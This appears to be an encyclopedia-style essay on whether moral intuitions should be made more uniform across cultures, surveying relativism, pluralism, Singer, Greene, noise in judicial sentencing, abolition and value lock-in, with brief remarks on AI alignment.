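# Should human moral intuitions be made more uniform across cultures?

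## What it would mean to make moral intuitions more uniform

A moral intuition is a judgement, made without conscious reasoning, that an act is right or wrong. People in different societies, and often in the same one, have different intuitions about the same acts. The standard examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) include polygamy, arranged marriage, suicide as a requirement of honour, and severe punishment for blasphemy or adultery. Ancient Greek writers discussed such differences, anthropologists studied them in detail in the twentieth century, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now encounter them when designing their systems. Some people regard the variation as a fault and want to reduce it, while others want to protect it. Much of the dispute depends on what would become more uniform, because "making moral intuitions more uniform"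 can refer to several quite different changes.

### What moral intuitions are

In *Intuitive ethics*, the psychologists Haidt and Joseph (2004) trace moral intuitions to the fast, automatic part of the mind, which we also use to size up a stranger at a glance. We usually reason in words later, and more slowly, to find arguments. Their example is a dilemma from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's research, which asks whether Heinz should break into a pharmacy to steal the drug that would save his wife's life. According to Haidt and Joseph, most people decide within a second or two and only then look for reasons.

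An intuition in this sense need not be inborn. Haidt and Joseph argue that people come prepared to react to four kinds of event, which concern suffering, hierarchy, reciprocity and purity, and that cultures build very different virtues on these reactions. Their evidence for the list is fairly thin. They reviewed five works by other social scientists and found that suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all of them. They added purity based on their own and others' research.

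The best-known test of moral intuitions is the trolley dilemma. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, you can pull a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In another, you can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Many people approve of the switch and recoil from the push, although each kills one person and saves five. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Joshua Greene and colleagues found in 2001 that "personal" cases such as the footbridge produce more activity in brain areas associated with emotion.

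Results like these may reflect the intuitions of particular cultures rather than those of people in general, because psychologists have mostly studied people they now label WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). American undergraduates make up a large part of the samples.

### Consistency, uniformity and truth

A person is morally consistent if they judge cases alike when the cases do not differ in any morally relevant way. Moral uniformity is agreement between different people or cultures in their judgements of the same case. Whether those judgements are true is a separate question. Philosophers dispute whether moral judgements can be true, and in what sense, but we can suppose for now that each case has a right answer.

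Uniformity across people is different from consistency within each person. If everyone in a town condemns an official from elsewhere for taking a bribe, but excuses a local official who takes the same bribe for the same reason, their intuitions are uniform but each of them is inconsistent. Two neighbours can each treat like cases alike and still disagree, if one thinks it wrong to kill any animal for food and the other thinks it always permissible.

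Truth is distinct from both agreement and consistency. Everyone in a slave-owning society could agree that slavery is just, apply that view without exception, and still be wrong. If one person dissented, she would be right even though no one agreed with her. And someone who rightly condemns a theft on Monday, then excuses an identical one on Tuesday because she is in a better mood, has made one true judgement without being consistent.

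Correctness, consistency and uniformity are connected, which probably explains why people confuse them. If every case has one right answer, a person who got every case right would also be consistent, and if everyone did so, their intuitions would be uniform. But consistent or uniform intuitions aren't necessarily correct, since both can result from a shared mistake.

Consistency is also less neutral than it sounds, because judging it requires deciding which differences between cases are morally relevant. The philosopher Peter Singer thinks that our different reactions to pulling the switch and pushing the man have no moral standing. He argues that evolution shaped our feelings about pushing because our ancestors could kill at close quarters, but that switches are too recent for it to have shaped our feelings about them. Someone who believes that using a man's body to stop the trolley is worse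 than redirecting a danger will see a relevant difference and no inconsistency. So accusing another person or culture of inconsistency involves a moral claim about which features of a case matter. Some inconsistencies are clearer. Hardly anyone would defend the order of the questions as morally relevant, yet in 2015 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order and wording of cases swayed the judgements of professional philosophers, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect.

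Philosophers usually try to resolve conflicts within one person's views through reflective equilibrium, a method John Rawls proposed in 1971. You start from the judgements you hold when you are informed and calm and have nothing to gain, and look for principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgement clash, you revise one or the other, considering the best arguments and your other beliefs about the world, until they all fit together. Someone who accepts the principle "always save the greater number" but recoils from pushing the man off the footbridge can give up the principle, qualify it, or decide with Singer that the reaction deserves no weight.

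Two careful people can use the method and still reach different conclusions, because they may begin from different judgements or resolve a conflict in different ways. T. M. Scanlon, one of its defenders, advises them to find where they diverged and ask who chose better there. If neither finds a mistake, he is willing to say that both views may be equally justified, which he regards as pluralism rather than relativism. Critics raise a more serious objection, also covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, that a set of beliefs may be coherent and still be fiction. Someone unshakeably convinced that random killing is a duty could make the rest of his views fit that conviction. Defenders reply that a scientist who starts with an unshakeable belief in creationism can also go through the motions of scientific method, and nobody blames the method for the result.

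### Universalizability

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare (1919–2002) made the demand for consistency more precise and called it universalizability. If I judge that someone ought to do something, I commit myself to the same judgement about anyone in a situation with the same general features, whether that person is you or me.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* describes Hare's example about debt. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. B can simply decide to have A imprisoned. But if B says that he *ought* to, he accepts a principle that creditors should imprison debtors when nothing else will recover the money. Under that principle C should imprison B, so few people in B's position will want to stand by that judgment.

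Some people will apply a harsh principle even to themselves. Hare's 1963 example was a "fanatic" who thinks debtors deserve harsh treatment, himself included. Such a person passes the test of consistency, but the test doesn't show that his ideal is true. Hare later argued that anyone who prescribes for every position in a situation must give equal weight to the preferences of everyone in it, which leads to a form of utilitarianism. If that argument had worked, consistency would have produced uniformity, since well-informed people who reasoned properly would all be weighing the same preferences. Most philosophers doubted that the logic of the word "ought" could establish such a specific morality, and without that step universalizability only requires each person's own judgments to be consistent.

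Uniformity in moral intuitions is also compatible with different customs. Hare distinguished a universal rule, which names no individuals, from a general one, which covers a wide class of acts. "Always give true evidence on oath" is as universal as "always tell the truth", but much less general. So a universal rule can still take local conditions into account. "Drive on the side of the road that local law prescribes" applies to everyone, though under it the British drive on the left and the French on the right. Similarly, someone who judges marriage customs by their consequences may hold that polygamy is right in some circumstances and wrong in others. Both judgements could be true without qualification, because the cases differ.

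### The burial customs and the levels of uniformity

A much older story shows how widely practices can differ under what may be one principle. The Greek historian Herodotus, writing in the fifth century BC (trans. A. D. Godley, 1920), tells how King Darius of Persia asked some Greeks at his court what price would persuade them to eat their fathers' dead bodies. They said no price would. Darius then asked the Callatiae, an Indian people who did eat their dead parents, what would persuade them to burn the bodies instead. They cried out that he should not speak of such a thing. Herodotus concluded that each nation, given the choice of all customs, would pick its own, that only a madman would mock such customs, and that custom is "lord of all".

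Moral intuitions could be made more uniform at the level of principles or of practices, and the two call for different changes. In Herodotus, the Greeks were horrified at the idea of eating their dead fathers, and the Callatiae at the idea of burning theirs. A natural reading is that both thought children must honour their dead parents and differed only over what honour required. Herodotus does not say so, and the two peoples may have cared about different things. But on the natural reading, a reformer who wanted them to share a principle would have nothing to change, while one who wanted them to share a practice would have to make one side do what appalled it.

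| Level | What would be the same everywhere | In the burial case |
|---|---|---|
| Gut reactions | The acts at which people feel approval or disgust | Both peoples recoil from eating the dead, or neither does |
| Principles | The general reasons people accept | Both hold that children must honour dead parents |
| Rules of conduct | The behaviour that communities expect | Both burn their dead |
| Laws | What states permit, require and punish | One statute on the disposal of bodies covers both |

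These levels can differ within a single society. When Haidt and Joseph interviewed American college students about eating a dead pet dog, or about harmless cannibalism, the students admitted to flashes of disgust but struggled to justify them. The disgust had persisted even though their culture no longer gave liberal students a morality of purity to appeal to. Law can also change before people's reactions do, as when a parliament bans a practice that most people in the country see nothing wrong with. Intuitions are not confined to the first row, either. As Rawls observed, people have considered judgements at every level of generality, and "promises bind" may seem obvious to someone just as quickly as the wrongness of a particular betrayal.

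Convergence is movement towards uniformity, whatever its cause. Two peoples may converge because each has thought the matter through and learned from the other. When a common influence such as a conqueror, a school system or a television network produces the change instead, the better word is homogenization.

### Three questions and three relativisms

Philosophers associate a kind of relativism with each of three separate questions: whether cultures differ morally, whether one moral view is correct, and whether anyone should reduce the differences.

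Descriptive relativism is the claim that moral disagreements between societies are deep and widespread, and matter more than their agreements. The Darius story appears to support this claim but may not. Wong (1998), in *Descriptive relativism*, notes that some apparent moral disagreements may arise because societies apply the same values in different conditions, while others rest on religious beliefs, such as those about the soul. He also gives the relativist's reply that these explanations do not fit disputes over eating animals, the status of the foetus, or sacrificing one innocent person for a hundred. How much disagreement remains after such explanations is an empirical question.

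Metaethical relativism is the view that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to the standards of a group or person. Philosophers who write simply of "moral relativism" usually mean this view. The main opposing view is objectivism, which holds that at least some moral judgements are true for everyone.

*Moral relativism* (Wong, 1998) defines normative relativism as the doctrine that it is wrong to pass judgment on or interfere with the practices of people who have adopted a different morality.

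Anthropologists did not always keep these claims apart. In 1947, while the United Nations debated universal human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that values are relative to cultures and that nobody can show one culture's values to be better than another's. Field studies of different customs cannot establish this. People may disagree because some of them have made a factual or logical mistake. Even if reasoning could not settle a disagreement, a sceptic could conclude that nobody knows the answer, and others could conclude that moral judgements are not the kind of thing that can be true. Worldwide agreement would not settle whether metaethical relativism is true either, since everyone might just happen to share a standard. But it would remove the main motive for relativism, because most arguments for that view start from disagreement.

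Metaethical relativism does not make every moral consensus true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* describes critics' objection that relativism makes slavery just by the norms of a slave society. A relativist can answer that justice depends on what the society's most basic standards imply, and that its members may have misread those standards. Before the Civil War, for example, American opponents of slavery could appeal to values their fellow citizens already professed. This answer is weaker where a society's basic standards really do favour slavery.

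Metaethical relativism does not imply tolerance either, though many people find the inference natural. If moral truth is relative to a society's moral code, and that code commands the society to convert its neighbours, then it is true for that society that it should interfere. An objectivist can think a foreign practice is wrong and still argue, following Locke or Mill, that outsiders should leave it alone. Wong has tried to connect relativism to tolerance by adding a moral premise, that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. If a society that restricts its press for the good of the community has no reason of its own to accept our case for free speech, then by this premise we should not interfere. But the premise is a moral principle, which a society may reject. Some psychological studies find that relativists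 tend to be more tolerant, but this correlation between attitudes does not show that relativism implies tolerance.

Interference can make moral intuitions more uniform, but argument, example and trade may do so too, so a person who opposes all coercion still has to decide whether convergence would be welcome.

### Machines and the three main positions

People who build AI now face the same choices. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are computer programs that learn from a vast body of text to predict which words come next. Alignment is the work of making an AI system act according to chosen human values or intentions, and somebody has to choose them. A company whose chatbot answers users in Cairo and Copenhagen must decide whether to tell both the same thing about a son who refuses to support his parents. Self-driving cars raise a related problem, and an online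 experiment called the Moral Machine turned the trolley dilemma into a survey about them.

People who want more uniformity believe that much moral variation comes from error, prejudice or accident, and that we have reason to reduce it as we would other mistakes. People who would leave the variation in place believe that different moralities preserve different real goods, and that pressure towards a single morality would destroy some of them. Others defend a shared minimum, a short list of moral requirements that binds every society but leaves each free to differ on everything else.

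## The case for making moral intuitions more alike

People have different reasons for wanting moral intuitions to be more alike. The philosopher Peter Singer thinks many of our intuitions are inherited mistakes. Two other philosophers, Michael Smith and Derek Parfit, expect that fully informed and rational people would agree about morality. The psychologist Joshua Greene argues that groups with clashing intuitions need a common standard to live together. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, who wrote a book on errors of judgment, object to judges deciding similar cases differently because it is unfair to the people judged.

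### Inherited mistakes

Philosophers often reject a moral theory because it conflicts with intuitions that most people share. In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) asks why those intuitions should count. He attributes some, such as our horror at pushing a man off a footbridge, to evolution, and others to culture. He suggests that we may think as we do about abortion, suicide and voluntary euthanasia because Christianity dominated our society for nearly two thousand years. Even people who have stopped believing may find it hard to lose the intuitions their parents and teachers gave them. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) quotes another passage, in which Singer also lists "warped views of sex and bodily functions" and customs that groups once needed to survive as sources of intuitions.

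An argument for uniformity built on these claims would run as follows:

1. Many moral intuitions come from sources that have no bearing on whether they are true, such as an abandoned religion or the needs of ancient groups.
2. We should not rely on an intuition that has such a source.
3. Much moral disagreement exists because different societies inherited different intuitions of this kind.
4. So if people stopped relying on them, they would disagree less.

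Singer's own conclusion is only that we should respect our intuitions less. The prediction that people would then disagree less needs separate support.

Singer takes part of his evidence from Haidt's research on judgements that people struggle to justify. In one story, a brother and sister have sex once, in secret, using two forms of contraception, and are happy about it afterwards. Many people still called this wrong after giving up every reason they had offered, so those reasons probably did not produce the judgement. Singer thinks we should find out what did before we trust the judgement.

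This is a good reason for suspicion, but suspicion won't necessarily bring people together. Singer points out that even universal intuitions may show only that we share an evolutionary history. His method could therefore reduce existing agreement as much as existing disagreement. For example, most people say it would be wrong to push the man off the footbridge. If Singer persuaded half of them otherwise, they would disagree more than they do now.

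The argument also depends on whether the person with the intuition has given up the belief behind it. A lapsed Catholic who still recoils from suicide may accept that her reaction comes from a belief she no longer holds. To persuade a practising Catholic, Singer would have to argue that her religion is false. Many disagreements between cultures are like this second case, because one society still practises a religion that the other has given up.

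Singer also needs some moral judgements to reason from, and he keeps the judgement that one death is a lesser tragedy than five. He argues that this judgement probably comes from reason, because evolution gave us no general love of mankind. He cites Greene's finding that the few people who approved of pushing the man took longer to answer, as if they had reasoned their way past an emotional reaction. Later experiments partly support this. According to *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement*, doing another mental task at the same time slowed people's answers only when those answers favoured saving more lives. Time pressure also made such answers less common, except where the act would save the most people for each one killed.

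These experiments concern how people reach an answer, and a slow answer can still be wrong. *The Epistemology of Ethical Intuitions* mentions an alternative to Singer's view from Woodward and Allman, who regard quick emotional reactions as harmless short-cuts. Savulescu and colleagues add that many, and arguably all, ethical theories rest on intuitions somewhere. If we follow a theory instead of the public's intuitions, we may be following the intuitions of a handful of philosophers. Singer concedes that separating rational judgements from inherited ones is a "large and difficult task", and calls his paper a sketch. His argument is most useful against individual intuitions, when we can name the belief behind an intuition and the people who share the intuition have already given up that belief.

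### What ideal reasoners would agree on

Smith expected agreement for a different reason. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he held that an act is right in particular circumstances if we would all want people to do it in those circumstances if we were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel 1999) identifies two claims that support this view: that statements about what people have reason to do can be true only if fully rational people would converge in their desires, and that we can have some confidence that they would. Smith was confident largely because moral argument tends to produce agreement in practice, and he expected ideal argument to produce more.

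Sobel thinks Smith justified neither claim. Gilbert Harman had already imagined a successful criminal who knows the facts, reasons well and still wants to get rich at other people's expense. Smith answered that such a man is intellectually arrogant, because he keeps his opinion when almost everyone else rejects it. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* presents this answer as inadequate. Smith's condition requires unanimity, so it would be defeated by a single criminal who could still want to profit at others' expense after every correction.

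Parents are a more sympathetic problem case. Suppose two children are drowning and each child's parents, all perfectly rational, want to save their own child. They may agree that parents should save their own children, but they want different children saved. *Convergence and the agent's point of view* (2024) proposes rethinking convergence to allow for such reasons. Ideal people would then agree on principles but still have different aims.

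Smith (2024), in *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, says that his earlier book gave the wrong account of how we can criticise people's desires for things as ends in themselves. This matters for convergence because people who start with different desires of this kind will end up with the same ones only if reasoning can correct them. Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, defends two moral principles that we have to weigh against each other, one close to a rule about how to treat people and the other close to a rule about producing good results. Two rational people might presumably weigh them differently.

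In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories agree. Kantians ask which principles everyone could rationally will, contractualists ask which ones nobody could reasonably reject, and rule consequentialists ask which ones would have the best results if everyone accepted them. Parfit thought the same principles would pass all three tests, and compared the three groups to climbers on different sides of one mountain. He also expected that people who knew the facts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences would come to hold similar moral beliefs. The philosopher Baumann argues that agreement between the theories could count against moral realism. In science, incompatible theories can account for the same evidence, and philosophers have used that possibility to argue against realism. The same argument could apply to ethics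 if three moral theories give the same verdicts for incompatible reasons.

Even if Smith and Parfit are right about what people would think under ideal conditions, no one has ever met those conditions, so it does not follow that we should make people's intuitions more alike now. We do not know what ideal reasoners would conclude, so a government that promotes "the rational view" is in practice promoting its own. A little more information can also push people apart. For example, two neighbours might agree about a disputed inheritance if they knew the whole family history, but they may quarrel more bitterly after each hears half of it.

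The way people come to agree matters too. Smith and Parfit care about convergence because it would come from each person's own reasoning. If a propaganda ministry produced the same agreement by repetition, the result would be homogenization. The ideal supports removing obstacles such as ignorance, fear and censorship, and then accepting whatever people conclude.

### A common standard for groups that clash

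In *Moral Tribes* (2013), Greene made a more practical argument, which does not depend on any prediction about ideal reasoners. He imagined several tribes of herders who live around a forest. Some own their animals in common, others divide everything into private plots, and each has moral feelings that keep its own system working. When the forest burns down, they all move onto the new pasture. Each tribe expects the others to live by its rules, and they fight, although each is full of people who behave well by its own standards.

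Greene concluded that moral intuitions are good at making people cooperate within a group but bad at settling conflicts between groups. When groups clash, neither can win the other over by appealing to its own feelings, so they need a standard that belongs to neither. Greene proposed utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most happiness, counting each person's happiness equally. He thought it could serve as a common currency because everyone cares about being happy and avoiding suffering, and everyone can see some appeal in impartiality.

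The obvious objection is that utilitarianism is one of the views in dispute. A believer who puts salvation above happiness will not see it as neutral, and neither will someone who thinks people have rights that no total of happiness can override. Appealing to impartiality does not settle the dispute either, because, as Savulescu and colleagues point out, moral theories agree that people have equal standing but interpret it in very different ways. Utilitarians count everyone's happiness equally, so they would divert a trolley from five people towards one. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that a strict egalitarian should presumably flip a coin, which would give all six people an equal chance of survival.

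Greene anticipated the objection. He claimed only that utilitarianism rests on values which members of every group already hold, not that it is the moral truth. He blamed our evolved reactions for making it seem monstrous in cases like the footbridge, much as Singer does. He also argued that it rarely supports anything so shocking in real life, since a society in which people pushed strangers off bridges would be unhappy. He wanted people to keep using their intuitions in everyday dealings with members of their own group, and to use utilitarianism as a common standard when groups disagree.

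I would be too much to expect this reply to satisfy the believer.

She may care about happiness and still rank it below obedience to God, since people can share a value without ranking it the same way. The reply is stronger against people who claim that the groups have nothing in common to argue from.

The need to get along also justifies less uniformity than Greene's standard would bring. The herders could stop fighting if they agreed on who grazes where, and each tribe could accept the agreement for its own reasons. They would need common rules of conduct and perhaps a common way of settling disputes, but they could still feel differently about private property.

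### Fairness to the people judged

In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) give the example of two judges in the same courthouse who pass different sentences on people who committed the same crime. They call such scatter noise and distinguish it from bias, an error that people share. In their summary of the book, Sibony and Sunstein compare the two to target shooting, where a biased team's shots cluster away from the bullseye and a noisy team's shots land all over the target.

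Both add to total error in the same way. If we measure error by squaring each miss and taking the average, then

average squared error = bias² + noise²

where bias is the average miss and noise is the standard deviation of the judgements. Suppose that the right sentence for a crime is five years. If one judge gives three years and another gives seven, the bias is zero, the noise is two, and the average squared error is four. If both give eight years, there is no noise at all, but the bias is three and the error is nine. So reducing noise reduces error if the average stays where it is, and two judges who agree can still do worse than two who differ.

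The argument from fairness is that people who have done the same thing under the same law should receive the same treatment, whether or not anyone knows the right sentence. Courts assign defendants to judges for reasons unrelated to what the defendants did. If the sentence depends on the judge, some people lose years of their lives by bad luck. Sunstein, in a University of Chicago podcast, calls such a system a lottery. Courts should therefore make their judges' decisions more alike.

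The best-known evidence comes from a 1979 survey of American federal judges. *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) describes interviews with 264 judges and bases its main results on 208 of them. Each judge read sixteen imaginary cases of bank robbery or fraud, with seven facts about each, and chose any combination of prison, supervision and fine. The average prison term was 84 months. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in sentences came from the facts of the case and how much from the judge.

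| Part of the sentence | Facts of the case | The judge | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to imprison | 37% | 10% | 53% |
| Length of prison term | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| Length of supervision | 1% | 55% | 44% |
| Size of fine | 4% | 38% | 58% |

The judge column covers only a judge's general harshness or leniency. An interaction is a combined effect, as when one judge is unusually hard on robbers but not on fraudsters. For prison terms, most interactions were of this kind, so the judge's total effect was larger than 21%.

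Sibony and Sunstein say that two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years on average, and the podcast's host says that the judges agreed unanimously on prison in only three of the sixteen cases. Neither figure appears in the original article. Clancy and colleagues do report that a majority of judges named the same main purpose for the sentence, such as deterring others or rehabilitating the offender, in only three cases. They warn that their figures indicate how much the judges disagreed but do not measure disparity in real sentences, since judges in court would know more than seven facts.

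*Noise in judicial decision-making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2025), a study from Poland, avoids some of these weaknesses. It used an exam in which 232 judicial candidates, with their careers at stake, spent up to six and a half hours sentencing the same defendant from a court file of over 100 pages. According to the Institute of Criminology at Cambridge, 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. Inattention can hardly explain this spread, though experienced judges may differ less than candidates at the start of their careers.

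The argument from fairness is very strong within a single court system. The judges apply the same law on behalf of the same state, and the defendant can't choose between them. Some of their disagreement about sentences is moral. Clancy and colleagues found that judges who thought it more important to keep offenders off the streets gave longer sentences, and that liberals gave shorter ones than conservatives. We might welcome that variety among citizens, but a defendant can fairly object to serving extra years because of his judge's politics. However, sentencing guidelines can bring judges' decisions closer together without changing their intuitions, even if each judge still thinks some of the sentences are too harsh.

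The argument is weaker between societies. If Norway and Texas punish burglary differently, no single authority has treated two burglars unequally, and each place may have chosen its law through its own politics. A critic could reply that people don't choose where they are born either, and a man who faces death for leaving his religion in one country would have faced no punishment in another. This is a serious complaint, but the injustice comes from the punishment rather than from the difference between countries. If every country executed people for leaving their religion, the punishment would no longer depend on birthplace, but the injustice would be far greater.

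### Why the end of slavery was good

The spread of opposition to slavery is strong evidence that moral convergence can be good. Many societies accepted slavery for most of recorded history. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, Brazil became the last country in the Americas to end slavery in 1888, and human rights law now forbids it everywhere. Forced labour continues, but hardly anyone publicly defends slavery or would want opinion on it to be as varied as it once was.

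Abolition was good because it freed people from being property, and it would have been good in a single country even if no other had followed. Agreement cannot be what made it good, because earlier societies had agreement too. The first abolitionists made moral opinion less uniform, and they were right to do so.

Some arguments for uniformity pass this test better than others. Error correction fits the case, since many defenders of slavery relied on false beliefs about race. Savulescu and colleagues mention the view that we owe the end of the slave trade, and moral progress generally, to people who used reason to challenge common intuitions. The need for coordination, taken alone, could have favoured the slaveholders. In 1850 the United States Congress tried to keep the peace between slave states and free states with a compromise that included a law for returning people who had escaped slavery.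 Under Greene's standard, that law would be wrong, but only because the content of the standard includes the suffering of the enslaved. Consistent courts would not have helped either, since judges who returned every fugitive would have had no noise in their rulings.

Agreement between countries made abolition more effective. When only some countries banned the slave trade, traders could sail under the flag of one that allowed it, and people who escaped were safe only in certain places. Those gaps closed as more governments joined the ban. But a general agreement to return fugitives would also have closed gaps, by leaving escaped slaves with nowhere to go.

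## The case for leaving moral variation in place

One reason to leave moral variation in place is that a society that had made everyone's intuitions alike might never have produced the first abolitionists, who held a minority view. Defenders of variation have several other reasons. Some deny that any single morality is true for everyone. Some think that good things conflict, and that people can rank them differently without anyone making a mistake. Others fear that the most powerful societies would write any common standard. You can accept one of these reasons and reject the rest, and they support different conclusions about what deserves protection.

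### Harman and morality as an agreement

Gilbert Harman, whose example of the successful criminal Smith had to answer, was one of the best-known defenders of relativism. According to his summary on PhilPeople, *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975) argues that morality arises when a group of people reach an implicit agreement about their relations with one another. His thesis concerns what he called inner judgements, which say that a particular person ought or ought not to do something. Harman thought such a judgement implies that the person has a reason to comply, and that someone outside the agreement may have no such reason.

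In *Harman's Moral Relativism*, Lomasky discusses Harman's example of a man whose job at Murder, Incorporated is to kill a bank manager named Ortcutt. The killer cares nothing for people who aren't gangsters. We can call him a loathsome criminal and urge the police to catch him. But Harman thought it would be a misuse of language to say that he *ought not* to kill Ortcutt, because our moral considerations carry no weight with him.

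Lomasky replies that telling the gangster he ought not to do it is pointless but meaningful. Telling a car that it ought not to have hit a pedestrian makes no sense, because a car cannot respond to reasons. But the gangster would understand "you ought to go and get it over with", and if that sentence makes sense, its denial should too. This is a good objection to Harman's claim about language, though it leaves open whether the gangster has any reason to listen.

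Harman also used his theory to explain why most of us think it worse to harm people than to fail to help them. If morality is a bargain between people of different wealth and strength, everyone gains from a rule against harm, but the rich and strong gain little from a demanding duty to help. Lomasky mentions Christopher New's objection that a strong, poor man would not gain much by agreeing to leave a weak, rich man alone.

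Even if the explanation is correct, it gives little reason to value existing moralities. If a society's morality reflects its members' bargaining power, the poor probably got a worse deal and may want a new one. Harman's theory also doesn't count against two societies joining in a single agreement.

### Wong's limits on adequate moralities

In *Natural Moralities* (2006), David Wong defended a more moderate view he called pluralistic relativism, which holds that there is more than one true morality but that human nature and circumstances limit which moralities can be true. Christopher Gowans, reviewing the book for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, explains that Wong began with an experience he called moral ambivalence, in which you disagree with someone about a serious moral question, see that she is reasonable, and become less sure that your own answer is the only right one. Wong thought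 that in such cases both people usually share the same values but rank them differently.

Wong derived his limits from the function of morality, which he thought was to sustain cooperation and help individuals flourish. Because people are strongly self-interested, an adequate morality must require them to return good for good in some form. It must also help people learn to set priorities and act on them. Children develop these abilities through the adults who care for them, so an adequate morality must support close relationships such as those in families. A morality that made one caste serve another and gave it nothing in return would presumably fail these requirements, but moralities that put community first and moralities that put individual rights first could both meet them. *Moral Relativism and Pluralism* (Wong, 2023) compares traditions of these two kinds and concludes that there is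 a "bounded plurality" of true moralities.

Gowans doubts that moral ambivalence is common, since many people can call an opponent reasonable without doubting their own view. He finds Wong more persuasive when he claims that the facts about human nature rule out some moralities but leave more than one. An objectivist could accept this claim and still believe in a single morality, with general principles that require different acts in different circumstances or sometimes permit either of two acts. Wong replies that societies also differ in their basic priorities, and that their circumstances do not determine which priorities are right.

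The limits are open to dispute. Gowans points out that Mahayana Buddhists believe everyone can overcome self-interest completely and live for the sake of all beings. If they are right, Wong's requirement of reciprocity is based on a limited understanding of human nature.

### Why relativism does not require tolerance

If Wong is right, a campaign for one worldwide morality would change the moral codes of some societies that had made no mistake. Relativism does not imply that we should leave those societies alone, though, since a society's own code may require it to interfere with others. A relativist could make tolerance the one universal moral truth, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that she would have to show this exception was not ad hoc.

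The word "normative" causes some of the confusion. In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, Harman (1978) accepts what he calls normative moral relativism. He means only that two people can be subject to different moral demands without sharing a deeper demand that explains the difference, which someone who favours conquest could also believe.

Wong tried twice to connect relativism to tolerance. His earlier argument used a moral premise about justifying interference to the people affected. He took this premise from Kant, who rejected relativism, so a relativist may not have reason to accept it. In *Natural Moralities* he argued that every adequate morality must include what he called accommodation, which means trying to live in peace with people one disagrees with and, where possible, learning from them and compromising. He thought this was necessary because some serious disagreement is inevitable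 and morality exists partly to keep people cooperating. This is a better argument, but it relies on the universal part of his theory, and an objectivist could use it too.

### Berlin and the conflict between real goods

Isaiah Berlin (1909–1997), a historian of ideas at Oxford, rejected relativism but thought that people could differ morally without being mistaken. His view, pluralism, was that there are many real goods, that some conflict, and that we have no common scale for weighing them. A judge who shows mercy to a thief gives up some justice, however wise she is. Berlin thought we can understand why another society values what it does even if we would choose otherwise, whereas relativism treats moral differences as matters of taste, like preferring coffee to champagne.

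Suppose a doctor tells two sisters that their father has a few months to live. The older sister wants to tell him so he can settle his affairs and say goodbye. The younger wants to wait until after New Year so the family can have one more happy gathering. Candour and family harmony are both valuable, but the sisters can't fully have both. If one culture usually puts candour first in such cases and another puts harmony first, neither has necessarily overlooked anything.

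Pluralism does not excuse every choice. If the younger sister wants silence because her father might otherwise change his will, she is serving neither good. If she thinks the news would kill him sooner, she may be wrong about the facts. The father has the most at stake, and he may rank the two goods differently from both daughters.

A critic could ask how Berlin knew that there is no correct ranking. Perhaps telling the father really is better, and we just find it hard to know. Berlin thought a correct ranking implausible for many conflicts, such as those between liberty and equality, but that doesn't prove there isn't one. If he was right and reason can't settle these conflicts, he may have conceded more to relativism than he wanted to.

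His pluralism gives us a good reason not to treat every difference in ranking as a mistake. Preserving the differences requires a further reason, such as the belief that the world is better when different societies realise different goods. That belief is attractive while people still want to live those different lives, but it is harder to say who would lose if every family freely came to prefer harmony.

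### Experiments in living and value lock-in

John Stuart Mill's argument for variation works even if there is one correct morality. In chapter 3 of *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that because human beings are fallible, they need different "experiments of living". People find out which ways of life are good partly by trying them, so society should let individuals live as they choose if they do not injure others. For example, until some couples tried a marriage between equals, nobody had much evidence about whether it would collapse into quarrelling.

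However, people with different moralities may measure the success of an experiment in living differently. If couples in equal marriages were happier but less devout, a secular observer and a religious one could draw opposite lessons. So these experiments can correct mistakes about what a way of life will be like, but they may not settle disagreements about what matters most.

Mill was defending individuals more than cultures. He thought custom was oppressive, and he would have objected to a village imposing its traditions on unwilling members. His tolerance also had an ugly limit, since he thought despotism was a legitimate way to govern peoples he called barbarians, provided it improved them.

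In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill warns of value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes dominant and stays so for an extremely long time. If the prevailing values of 1700 had become permanent, slavery would still be accepted. We are probably wrong about something serious too, and lock-in would preserve the error. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could make lock-in possible, because a machine could pursue the same goals indefinitely, while human rulers die and their successors change course.

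This is an argument against irreversible uniformity. If nearly everyone in a country came to agree about euthanasia, they could still change their minds as long as critics could speak and win people over. MacAskill accepts that keeping the future open may mean locking in a few things, such as free speech. The value of experiments doesn't justify keeping a slave society going in order to learn from it, because Mill's condition about injuring others rules that out.

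### Who writes the common standard

The American Anthropological Association published a statement on human rights in 1947, but its members never voted on it, according to *Human rights* (Englund, 2016). The anthropologist Melville Herskovits wrote the statement in a personal capacity, in response to a survey by UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, according to the association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights*. Herskovits asked how a universal declaration could avoid expressing only the "values prevalent in the countries of Western Europe and America".

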